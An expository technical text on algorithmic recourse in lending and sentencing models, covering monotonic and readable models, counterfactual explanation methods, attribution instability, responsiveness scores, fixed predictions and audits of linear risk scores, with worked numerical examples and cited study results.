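The single query doesn't tell the applicant what to change. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for finding a minimal set of features whose change can reverse a decision. "Minimal" means that if the applicant left any one of these features as it is, no change to the others in the set would be enough.

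The method starts with two profiles, one with every feature at its worst possible value and one with every feature at its best. The model gives them different decisions. The method then goes through the features one at a time, setting each to the applicant's actual value in both profiles. If the two decisions still differ, the feature can stay at the applicant's value. If they now match, the method adds the feature to the set and restores its worst and best values. This takes two queries per feature, so a model with 20 features needs 40.

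If an applicant has been refused and the decision is yes or no, the worse profile always leads to a refusal, so only the better one matters. Suppose that within two years she could raise her income to 3.0, reduce her debt payments to 0.9 and reach four years in the job. The following steps use these limits as the best values.

| Step | Income, debt payments, years | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
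| Start with her best values | 3.0, 0.9, 4 | 24.5 | Approval is possible |
| Return income to 2.8 | 2.8, 0.9, 4 | 22.5 | Income can stay as it is |
| Return debt payments to 1 | 2.8, 1, 4 | 21 | Debt payments can stay as they are |
| Return years to 2 | 2.8, 1, 2 | 17 | Years in the job must change |

She only needs more time in her job, but this result depends on the order in which the lender checks the features. If the lender starts with years in the job and leaves that feature at two years, her score is still 30 − 13.5 + 4 = 20.5, so it doesn't need to change. She then needs both the higher income and the lower debt payments, because she would score only 19 without the cut in debt payments and 18.5 without the raise.

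Both sets are minimal, even though one contains twice as many features as the other. The method doesn't show which set would be easier or more realistic for her to change, or how large the change has to be. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) stress in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that this type of explanation identifies features that make a different decision possible, but doesn't guarantee that any particular change to them will produce it.

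When only one feature has to change, a monotonic model makes it easy for a lender to work out by how much. The feature's best value is certain to work, and the lender can find the smallest sufficient change by repeatedly halving the gap between a value that fails and one that works. If four years in the job is enough for an applicant and two is not, the lender tries three, which scores 19 and fails, and then three and a half, which scores 20 and passes. A few more queries would confirm that she can't qualify any sooner. When several features can change, there is no single smallest change, because she can make a larger change to one and a smaller change to another.

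A lender could instead give her every minimal set and let her choose, but there may be too many. If a model with 20 features approved anyone who improved any ten of them, there would be 184,756 minimal sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the number of sets exceeds half the number of features is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The lists were short in their tests, though. On a diabetes data set, they found about nine explanations per person on average, counting both reasons for the decision and ways to change it.

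*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews which models allow software to compute counterfactuals quickly. It lists monotonic models, single decision trees and simple linear classifiers among them, and reports that the task is generally hard for neural networks and ensembles. The review overstates what is known about monotonic models, because it defines a counterfactual as the smallest change that alters the decision, while the 2021 paper it relies on for these models finds only a minimal set of features.

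The single query and the search for a minimal set both work without looking inside the model, so a lender can use them on an ensemble of hundreds of trees or a large neural network, provided that it can run the model and knows for certain that the model is monotonic. Marques-Silva and colleagues also tested a companion method for finding features sufficient to explain a decision against Anchor, a popular tool that doesn't use monotonicity. On a bankruptcy data set, their method made 24 calls to the model and Anchor made 1,217. On the diabetes data, the figures were 16 and 2,967. Anchor's explanations had exceptions in 64% of the bankruptcy cases and 19% of the diabetes cases. The tests covered only 39 and 69 cases, so these error rates may not carry over to other data, but the low number of calls follows from the method's design.

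### What readability adds

The applicant can work out her own options if she can read a monotonic model's rule. Otherwise, she depends on the lender to query the model and tell her the results.

She can see how much she has to change. For linear models, Ustun and colleagues present this as a "flipset", a table of the features to change, with their current and required values. The full rule also lets her combine changes. One more year in the job would earn her two of the three points she is missing, and a raise of 100 a month would earn the third.

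A lender that chose which changes to recommend to an applicant would have to guess which ones she would find easiest. Barocas and colleagues point out that the usual methods base this guess on how widely each feature varies in the training data. An extra year in the job might count as much as $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

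A readable rule also shows the applicant what she must not let get worse. Barocas and colleagues note that advice to raise her income might not mention that her time in the job counts too. From the loan rule, she can calculate that a new job would have to pay 3.5, not 3.1, to make up for the years she would lose.

Ignatiev and colleagues build this kind of warning into explanations of complex models, including tree ensembles and neural networks. Their explanations list which features to change, to what values, and which other features must stay as they are. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a steady job and savings. An applicant with only a steady job could qualify by saving, but only if she kept the job. If she found a guarantor instead, losing the job wouldn't matter. Complete advice therefore has to mention the job, even though this rule is monotonic.

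The applicant can also see how features she can't change affect her score. If the rule took 10 points off for any past default, an applicant with a default would know that she had to make up those points elsewhere, for example with another 1,000 a month in income. She might find that no realistic combination of changes was enough.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) argues that even models widely regarded as interpretable can give explanations full of redundant conditions. For example, a decision tree might first test whether an applicant has been in her job for three years, then approve her if her income is at least 3, whatever the result of the first test. If she followed only her own path through the tree, she would think that her time in the job had mattered.

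Monotonicity can also make decisions easier to explain. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) looked for minimal sets of features that would keep a tree's decision the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, if all the other features varied at random. They found a fast method for monotonic trees, and proved that none exists for decision trees in general if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

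Readability can also partly make up for a lack of monotonicity. If the lender published its rising and falling curve, the applicant could see that she would qualify from three and a half years in her job until four years and four months, and apply then. If she needed the loan later, she would have to make up the lost points another way. At five years she would need 200 more in monthly income than she has now, and at six years 500 more.

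## Can an explanation added afterwards give recourse from a black box?

A lender whose model is neither readable nor monotonic could keep using it and add software that finds a way for each refused applicant to qualify. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make the best-known case for this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They think a person may want an explanation to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires knowing how the model works inside.

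Seeing a model's inner workings might not help a rejected loan applicant. One small neural network in the paper has 941 weights, while people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An explanation such as "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" is easy to understand, and the lender can give it without revealing a trade secret. The lender can also confirm that it is exactly right for that one changed profile by running the model on it.

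### Searching for the nearest approval

The method looks for a profile x′ that gets the wanted score y′ and is as close as possible to the applicant's own profile x:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score, the second penalises distance from the applicant, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the software finds the best x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

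For the distance, the paper suggests

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median of people's distances from the median value. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, tends to produce advice that changes only a few features.

Suppose the invented lender's past applicants have a MAD of 0.6 for income, 0.25 for debt payments and 2 for years in the job. For the applicant who is three points short, the raise of 0.3 has a distance of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The cut in debt payments has a distance of 0.8 and the eighteen-month wait 0.75, so the software recommends the raise. If incomes varied only half as much, the raise would have a distance of 1 and the software would recommend waiting. The advice she gets therefore depends partly on how much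 past applicants' incomes vary.

The paper shows how much the distance measure matters, using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. With the MAD-weighted distance, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For both black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white. The students couldn't act on this change, but it exposed the model's bias and would have given them grounds to contest the prediction.

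The search moves in small steps from a starting point and can stop at an approved profile that is not the nearest one. The paper's remedy is to run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

### Why advice can jump

People with nearly identical profiles would reasonably expect similar advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that an attribution method cannot always meet this expectation and also provide recourse. An attribution method gives each feature a weight, and this includes counterfactual explanations if the weights are the recommended changes. To provide recourse, the weights must point in a direction that leads to a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. To be robust, the weights must also change continuously, so that a tiny change in the person's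 features never makes the advice jump. For almost any way of measuring what people want, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

Even a one-feature model with the score f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2 in either direction.

- Someone at x = −1 has a score of 1. Moving left to −3 gives her 9, but moving right never gets her above 1, so the advice must be to move left.
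- Someone at x = 1 is in the opposite position, so the advice must be to move right.
- Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed in either direction.

A negative number means "move left" and a positive number means "move right". If the advice is negative at −1, positive at 1 and never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. The person at that point gets no direction, even though they could have succeeded by moving. For this model, SmoothGrad, a common attribution method, gives the weight 2x, which is smooth but equals zero at x = 0, so the person there gets no advice.

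The problem does not arise for a model that is monotonic in its only feature. The contradiction occurs only when some people must lower the feature and others must raise it. If a higher value is always better, "increase it" is the right advice for everyone who has any recourse, and it never has to change.

With several features, monotonicity alone is not enough. Suppose a lender measures income and savings on scales where 1 is sufficient, and approves anyone who reaches 1 on either. Suppose also that applicants can move a total distance of at most 1. Someone with 0 on both can qualify by raising either one, but not by dividing her effort between them. An applicant with slightly more income and slightly less savings can qualify only by raising her income, while one with slightly less income and slightly more savings can qualify only by raising her savings. These two applicants need very different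 advice, however similar they are. The rule is monotonic and easy to read, so the theorem applies to some white-box models too.

The result depends on each applicant having a single budget of effort shared across features. If each feature had its own limit instead, advice to improve every feature as far as possible would work whenever any advice did, and it would change smoothly with the applicant's profile, but it would also be the most demanding advice possible. Fokkema and colleagues identify a more useful exception. If people can change every feature and any blend of two approved profiles is also approved, the nearest approved profile changes smoothly with the applicant's own. Linear scorecards meet the condition on blends, as do additive models in which each feature's curve gets flatter as the feature improves.

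The jumps matter more for some models than for others. With x², a person who follows her neighbour's advice may move in the wrong direction. In the income-or-savings case, the neighbour's advice may not be enough to get her approved, but it can't lower her score. Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority over smoothness, and suggest giving people a set of options. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to give people a single recommendation, but it does not show that black boxes cannot offer recourse.

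### Manipulation and faithfulness

A dishonest developer can exploit the weakness of the search. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built neural networks that seemed to offer recourse requiring similar amounts of change from two groups. After a slight alteration to the favoured group's data, the search found recourse that required about half as much change from them on German credit data, and as little as a twentieth on US crime data. In one illustration, the alteration was half a year in a man's age. An auditor who ran the usual search on the real data would have seen little difference between the groups.

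The search missed the easier options because it stopped too early. An auditor who checked every reachable profile would have found them. Slack and colleagues also found that starting the search from slightly altered data reduced the largest advantage from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, although the manipulated model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. They tested only neural networks, so it's unclear how easily a developer could manipulate trees or rule lists in the same way.

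Lenders commonly use attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME to choose the reasons they give for refusals. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, and LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour for inputs close to one applicant's. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP's feature rankings across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest features kept fairly stable ranks, but those in the middle often moved a lot. The last reason or two on an applicant's notice might therefore depend on which model the lender chose. This variation may reflect real differences in how the models use the features rather than a flaw in SHAP.

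Fokkema and colleagues cite a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME are stable, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in arguing that approximating a complex function with a simpler one makes instability unavoidable. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem shows that such stable methods cannot also provide recourse for every model.

Rudin's more basic objection is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simple stand-in that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even a stand-in that always agreed might use different features. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead use age and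 criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This is a strong argument against stand-in models but a much weaker one against counterfactual explanations, because a statement about one profile doesn't have to describe the whole model. Rudin objects that a lender giving a counterfactual explanation can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, especially as how hard each change is may shift while she tries. A single recommendation from a scorecard would have the same problem unless she could see the scorecard.

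Even a true counterfactual can fail if something else about the applicant gets worse in the meantime. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that no method can always offer a change that works regardless of the person's other features, so this limit applies to white-box models too.

### Naming features that would help

Cheon and colleagues propose replacing attribution scores with responsiveness scores. The responsiveness of feature j is the share of the possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

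μⱼ(x) = Pr( the model approves x + a, given that a is in Aⱼ(x) )

Here Aⱼ(x) contains the changes a person could make to feature j, along with any resulting changes to other features. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0.

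Computing the scores requires only running the model on chosen profiles, so they work for any black box. Cheon and colleagues tested them on three public lending data sets with 5,842, 1,000 and 120,268 people. On each, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model (the last two are ensembles of trees), then looked at the people each model refused. They made all features discrete so that they could check every change, and excluded only changes that nobody could make, so real applicants would have fewer options.

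The table shows percentages of refused applicants. The last column gives the percentage for whom at least one of SHAP's top four features would have been enough by itself.

| Data and model | No way to qualify | One feature is enough | Two or more needed | SHAP names a feature that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.7 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
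| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 0.9 |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 53.2 |
| Give Me Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 56.7 |

For the HELOC logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP's explanations contained no feature that the applicant could have changed alone to qualify, but 59% of refused applicants had no such feature. Among the other 41%, SHAP identified one for just over half, and LIME for fewer than a fifth. SHAP did worse on the German credit data, where about 70% of refused applicants could have qualified by changing one feature, but it identified such a feature for almost none of them. Only 9 of the 36 features in that data set can change. When Cheon and colleagues restricted SHAP to those 9, its success rate for the logistic regression rose from 0% to 34.9%.

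SHAP also failed on logistic regression, a linear model, so model complexity can't be the main cause. SHAP measures how much a feature contributed to the prediction, and a feature can contribute a lot even if the applicant can't change it, or can't change it enough. Complex models also didn't always leave people with fewer options. On HELOC, XGBoost left more than twice as many people with no way to qualify as logistic regression did, but on Give Me Credit, the random forest left only 0.2% in that position, against 15.6% for logistic regression.

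Complex models did produce strange advice. In a follow-up test, Cheon and colleagues kept only the continuous features of Give Me Credit and studied 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model had refused. One was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, refused her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have qualified him was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP or LIME named any feature that would lead to approval if changed in the direction people expect, and keep doing so past some threshold. If the model had been monotonic in credit use and income, neither case could have occurred.

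Responsiveness scores treat every possible change as equally likely, although a small raise is easier to get than a large one. They also cover only one feature at a time, so someone whose features all score 0 may still be able to qualify by changing two together. For continuous features, Cheon and colleagues estimated the scores from 500 sampled changes. If none of the 500 works, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of possible changes would work, but a narrow range of successful values could still exist.

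They also suggest withholding explanations from people who have no way to qualify, and alerting developers or regulators instead. US lenders can't do that, because they must state the principal reasons for a refusal. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, a lender that uses credit scoring may not omit any of those reasons. A lender could add responsive features to the notice as advice, but not list them in place of the real reasons.

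### Guarantees for nonlinear models

Researchers have started to work out when advice from a nonlinear model is certain to hold. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) studies the kind of advice that takes the least computation, which divides the missing points by the slope of the score at the applicant's current position. This is exact for a linear rule. Suppose the invented lender gives less credit for each extra bit of income, so that a raise of t adds 10t − 3t² points, at least for raises of up to 1.5. The slope at the applicant's current income is still 10, so the shortcut gives a required raise of 0.3. That adds only 2.73 points and leaves her still short, at 19.73. She needs a raise of about 0.333, or 333 a month.

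If the curve bent upwards, the advice would work, but she would have to change more than necessary. No method that uses only the score and slope at her current position can avoid both errors, because two models can have the same score and slope there and then bend in opposite directions. In Yueksel's tests on shallow models without special training, the shortcut got everyone to the approval threshold on German credit data but only 74% of people on COMPAS data.

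A lender can correct for this by adding a safety margin. It sets aside some refused applicants, measures how far each would actually have to move to be approved, and chooses a margin large enough for, say, 90% of them. If new applicants resemble the old ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the advice will take a new applicant far enough or that the method will give no advice. This is an average over applicants, and the chance may be much lower for some types of people. The guarantee also covers only the first point of approval on the path. If the score can fall again after that point, an applicant who follows the advice in full might pass it and be refused again. This can't happen with a monotonic model, as long as every recommended change is in a favourable direction.

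Yueksel concludes that testing many points along each applicant's path is better than any of these shortcuts when feasible for the lender. The paths in the paper may include changes that people can't make, unless the lender adds limits to exclude them. *ElliCE* (2026) pursues a different guarantee, recourse that is provably robust across a set of models with similar accuracy.

The lender could also let applicants query the model. Karimi and colleagues list more than twenty recourse tools that need only query access. How much an applicant learns from each query depends on the model. If it is monotonic in income and she is refused at an income of 3.0, she knows that any lower income would also have been refused. If the model is not monotonic in credit use, the applicant who was using 99% of her credit might try 55%, be refused, and never try 66%, which would have been enough.

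Nonlinear models can therefore support recourse, but only with more checking. For each applicant, the lender has to confirm that the model approves the recommended profile and find out what happens if she falls short of it or goes past it. Establishing that an applicant has no recourse is harder, because an ordinary search can miss a route that exists. The lender must rule out every profile she could reach. Most of this extra work is needed because scores can rise and then fall, not because the model is unreadable. If the black box is monotonic and applicants can change each feature separately, the single-query test is enough.

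## When does a simple monotonic rule still leave people unable to change the outcome?

If a rule is monotonic, a favourable change never hurts an applicant, and if it is also readable, she can see which changes are favourable, but she may still be unable to make any of them. Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with an invented data set of 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. The most accurate rule for these borrowers approves everyone except those with both features. This rule is simple, and it is monotonic because a "no" on either feature never counts against anyone. But people can't undo an earlier application or get younger, so the lender will refuse the 42 borrowers with both features however often they apply, including 15 who would have repaid.

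### What guarantees recourse

Ustun and colleagues show that a linear rule offers recourse to everyone if it approves some profiles and people can change every feature it uses, whatever its current value. A refused applicant can then copy an approved profile feature by feature. The proof doesn't depend on the rule being linear, so the condition would also work for a neural network. Ustun and colleagues suggest that anyone assessing a model screen it by asking whether the people affected can change all of its features.

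Most credit models would fail this test because they use features such as age or past defaults. Everyone may still have recourse, depending on how far the other features can change. One feature that can change without limit would be enough, since an applicant who could keep raising her income could make up any shortfall. But this recourse is of little use if she has to go from $50,000 a year to $1 million. If every feature has a limit, a single immutable feature can leave some people unable to change the outcome.

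Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of five things that anyone can do, such as opening a savings account, and subtracts two points for ever having defaulted. The lender approves scores of four or more. An applicant who has defaulted can score at most three, so she has no recourse, even though the scorecard is simple and every weight has a sensible sign. Training for accuracy won't necessarily remove the problem. Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate possible rule refuses everyone who lacks a certain immutable feature.

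### Finding the cheapest change

To check a linear rule on real people, Ustun and colleagues search for the action a that costs a person least:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ t and a in A(x)

Here x is the person's features, t is the approval threshold and A(x) is the action set. For each feature the person can change, the software lists the possible changes, such as raises of 100, 200 and 300 a month, along with "no change". It must select exactly one item from each list. Each item has a variable that equals 1 if the software selects it and 0 if not.

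This makes the search an integer program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can discard large batches of combinations without trying each one. The solver returns either the least demanding combination that reaches the threshold or a proof that none does, and in the paper's tests it took less than a tenth of a second per person. The proof still holds when a list of changes replaces a continuous range, provided that the list includes the largest possible change in each direction.

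If features change independently, the single-query test is enough to show whether a person has recourse under a linear rule. The integer program also finds the option that takes the least effort, and it can handle extra restrictions, such as a limit of changing only one of three features.

The cost measure that Ustun and colleagues use for audits is based on percentiles:

cost(a) = the largest value of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)| over all the features j that can change

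Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature j is v or lower. Suppose 40% of the invented lender's applicants earn 2.8 or less and 55% earn 3.1 or less. For the applicant who scored 17, the raise from 2.8 to 3.1 has a cost of 0.15 because it moves her up 15 percentiles. If someone's lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, they must move at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles to qualify.

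This measure puts money, years and numbers of credit cards on the same scale, but it counts only the largest shift, so changing ten features by 10 percentiles each is rated as easier than changing one by 15. To choose what to recommend to an individual, Ustun and colleagues use a different measure, which adds up the changes and rates a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than one from the 50th to the 55th. Both measures rest on the assumption that percentiles reflect difficulty, which may be true of income but is less obviously true of, say, the number of open credit lines.

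### Shorter rules can remove recourse

Developers often shorten a linear rule by training it with a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the rule's weights. A stronger penalty pushes more of the weaker weights to zero, which leaves fewer features and makes the rule easier to read.

Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regression models with nine different penalties on records of 30,000 credit card customers. They assumed that people could change their spending and payments and increase their education, but could not change features such as age or credit history. The choice of penalty had little effect on test error but a large effect on recourse. With weak penalties, everyone the model refused had a way to qualify. With stronger ones, some people had none, and the median person who did have one had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, compared with at least 20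 under weak penalties.

People lost recourse because of one immutable feature, which recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. As the penalty removed features that people could change, anyone with a default had fewer ways to make up for it. The same thing can happen with the five-point scorecard. If the lender required three points instead of four, an applicant who had defaulted could qualify by doing all five things. If the developer then cut the list to three things and lowered the requirement to two points, she could reach only one point and would be permanently excluded.

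Sparsity helps an applicant read the rule but can reduce what she can do about it. The sparsity penalty doesn't depend on whether people can change a feature, so it may drop several changeable features and keep a record of old defaults because the record predicts well. This conflict isn't inevitable. A short rule that used only changeable features would give everyone recourse, and Ustun and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest a general relationship between the penalty and recourse.

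One remedy is to replace "has ever defaulted" with "has recently defaulted". The new feature is just as easy to read, and people can improve it by waiting. A developer could also audit several models before choosing one, since in this experiment some models gave everyone recourse and were almost as accurate as the best.

### People missing from the training data

A rule can also disadvantage people who were scarce in the developer's data. Young adults often lack the credit history to get a loan, so lenders have few records of how they repay. Ustun and colleagues simulated this shortage using the Give Me Credit data on 150,000 people. They trained one model on 112,500 of them and another on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35. They set each model's threshold so that 10% of people would get the favourable outcome, and assumed that people could change everything except their age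 and number of dependants.

For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. Since the approval rate and the possible actions were the same, the missing records must account for the gap, though a reader could not tell from the second model's weights that any records were missing.

The paper lists four ways for one 28-year-old to qualify under the first model and one under the second. One of the four was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. No lender would want to give that advice, and its presence on the list shows that training had given the feature the wrong sign. Monotonicity constraints would have ruled out this option, and could have left the 28-year-old with fewer ways to qualify.

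A third experiment compared men and women in the German credit data, using a model that did not include gender. Among people with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk, recourse could still be harder for one gender than the other.

### Linked features

If the applicant with a score of 17 changes jobs for an income of 3.1, her score drops to 16 because she loses her two years with her current employer. Barocas and colleagues point out that the link between income and time in the job can also help her. If she waits for a raise from her current employer, she also gains time in the job, so she needs a smaller raise than the advice implies.

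Links between features can also make recourse appear to exist when it doesn't. Suppose the applicant needs the loan within six months and can't reduce her debt payments. She could start a new job at once with an income of 3.3, or keep her current job with an income of 2.8.

| After six months | Income | Debt payments | Years in the job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays in her job | 2.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 28 − 15 + 5 = 18 |
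| She changes jobs | 3.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33 − 15 + 1 = 19 |
| The best value of each feature | 3.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 33 − 15 + 5 = 23 |

She can't have both the new income and the old job, and neither of her real options reaches 20. A lender that checked only the last row would wrongly tell her that she could qualify. The rule is readable and monotonic, but her refusal is a fixed prediction for those six months.

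### How common are fixed predictions?

To measure how often this happens, Kothari and colleagues built the reachable set of each person in three public credit data sets. Their software finds the smallest action a person could take, records the profile it leads to, forbids that action and searches again until no actions are left. It can then run any model on those profiles.

If 5% of all the good borrowers in the data have profiles that a refused applicant could reach, any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of good borrowers must approve at least one of those profiles, and so must give the applicant recourse. This works only if the data are dense enough to include other people whose profiles she could reach.

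The only limits on actions were indisputable ones, such as being unable to erase a past late payment, so the results are minimums. The table gives the percentage of refused applicants with fixed predictions, with the model's AUC on new data in brackets. HELOC is a data set from FICO, the credit-scoring company, on home equity credit lines.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
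|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% (0.788) | 22.3% (0.788) | 31.3% (0.785) |
| German credit | 7.4% (0.760) | 7.1% (0.761) | 28.6% (0.794) |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% (0.844) | 16.5% (0.844) | 0.2% (0.793) |

On HELOC, the random forest and XGBoost were almost equally accurate, but the forest left nine more of every 100 refused applicants with no way to qualify. A lender that compared only accuracy would miss this difference. No type of model was consistently better for applicants. Logistic regression, the easiest of the three to read, did about as well as XGBoost on all three data sets, but on Give Me Credit it left far more people unable to qualify than the less accurate random forest did. How the developer trains a model may matter as much as its type. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, XGBoost left 53.1% of refused HELOC applicants with no way to qualify, more than twice the figure here.

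A fixed prediction can also perpetuate itself. Lenders only learn whether someone repays if they approve the loan, so an applicant whom the model always refuses never builds the repayment record that would show she was a good risk. Kothari and colleagues connect this to the 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, whose creditworthiness lenders can't judge.

### Advice that nobody could follow

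Tools that search for recourse often miss fixed predictions and recommend impossible changes instead. Kothari and colleagues tested two such tools: the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, set up to treat each feature separately, and DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations for any type of model.

For the HELOC logistic regression, the integer program produced advice for 85.9% of refused applicants, but 41.1% of refused applicants got advice that broke at least one of the limits. For XGBoost on the same data, DiCE produced advice for 57.3%, and almost three-quarters of that advice was impossible. DiCE also found no advice for 21.1% of refused applicants who did have recourse. Across all data sets and models, 2.2% to 57.7% of refused applicants got impossible advice.

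Most of the impossible advice came from ignoring links between features. For example, a person can't have three credit cards with a balance and only two credit cards in total, but a tool that handles each feature separately may recommend that. Such mistakes are hard to spot by eye when the advice changes several features, and about 27% of people in one of the tests got advice that changed five or more features.

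Simple assumptions about what people can do therefore make a model look much better than it is. When the integer program included only basic limits, such as immutable features and whole numbers, 99.9% of the people whom the HELOC logistic regression refused seemed to have recourse. Adding the constraint that some features can move in only one direction lowered the figure to 85.9%. Adding the links between features lowered it to the true figure, 77.8%. Without those links, the tool would have given advice to about 8% of refused applicants even though nothing they could do would get them approved.

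### Groups with no way out

Checking people one at a time can miss fixed predictions for those who haven't applied yet. Lawless and colleagues therefore look for confined regions, which are ranges of features (such as "male and aged 21 to 25") where every possible person has a fixed prediction. Their method works for linear rules.

The method uses a list of linear inequalities to express the claim that someone in the region could get approved by taking an allowed action. According to Farkas' lemma, the inequalities have no solution exactly when multiplying them by non-negative numbers and adding them up can produce a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The software searches for the largest region for which it can produce such a contradiction. Features that must be whole numbers complicate the search, but Lawless and colleagues prove that under common types of limits the software can treat them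 as continuous and still get the right answer. Checking a region took less than five seconds on average.

One study checked sparse logistic regression models for recourse, meaning whether people could change the model's decision, and grouped people who shared the same immutable features. In the Give Me Credit data, everyone had recourse in 60.1% of the 715 groups, and nobody had it in 18.3%. In the HELOC data, everyone had recourse in 54.2% of the 155 groups, and the rest were mixed. An auditor who tested only the people in the HELOC training data would have wrongly cleared 37.4% of the groups. The missed cases appeared in the held-out test data in only 1.9% of groups, but a lender that uses a model for years will see many more applicants than the test data contains.

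Lawless and colleagues also audited a rule that anyone can read, the points-based score that Pennsylvania developed to help its courts with sentencing. They needed only the published rule, not data about defendants. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a score below 5 means low risk (about 18% of offenders) and a score of 12 or more means high risk (about 4%). They held age and gender fixed and let everything about a defendant's convictions change, which is far more freedom than any real defendant has. Two groups still could never score as low risk. One is men aged 21 to 25, whose age and gender alone are worth at least 5 points.

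*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) says the audit shows that the score predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history. That overstates the result, because a defendant who misses the low-risk category normally lands in the middle one with most other offenders. Missing the low-risk category can still hurt him, since low-risk offenders may be candidates for diversion from the usual punishments. The paper also notes that outside experts had audited the score periodically without catching the problem. Because the rule is readable, they could easily have found it by adding up the points for age and gender.

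The same paper looked for the problem in data on 29,400 defendants from New York State, using models that predict rearrest within three years of release. The tests assumed that defendants could clear their prior arrests and take part in more programmes. Even so, 5,084 people had predictions that were effectively fixed, meaning that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would help. The paper gives this as 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all the defendants, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. Logistic regression had the same problem as the more complex model.

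When the researchers assumed that defendants could change their age at release or their record of drug abuse, most of the fixed predictions disappeared. They conclude that removing these features would largely solve the problem. This doesn't follow, because a developer who removes a feature also has to retrain the model or move its threshold, and people may end up no better off.

Pennsylvania's risk score gives men one extra point, which outside reviewers recommended removing. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) calculated that men would gain nothing from this, because the cut-off for low risk would also fall by one point, from 5 to 4. The share of women in the low-risk category would drop from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the commission kept gender in the score partly because of this. Removing it would also have created a new group who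 could not be rated low risk, however clean their records. If age and gender together give a man of 21 to 25 at least 5 points, his age alone must be worth at least 4, so women of the same age could not have scored below the new cut-off.

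## How is monotonicity built into scorecards, additive models and trees?

Models trained on records of past borrowers are often not monotonic, because the records contain noise and coincidences. Developers therefore add constraints. A linear rule needs only one condition per feature, while an ensemble of trees needs a check at every split.

### Linear rules and scorecards

Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss, which measures how badly the rule fits past borrowers. To make the loan rule monotonic, the developer minimises the same loss but limits the sign of each weight:

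minimise loss(w), subject to w_income ≥ 0, w_debt ≤ 0, w_years ≥ 0

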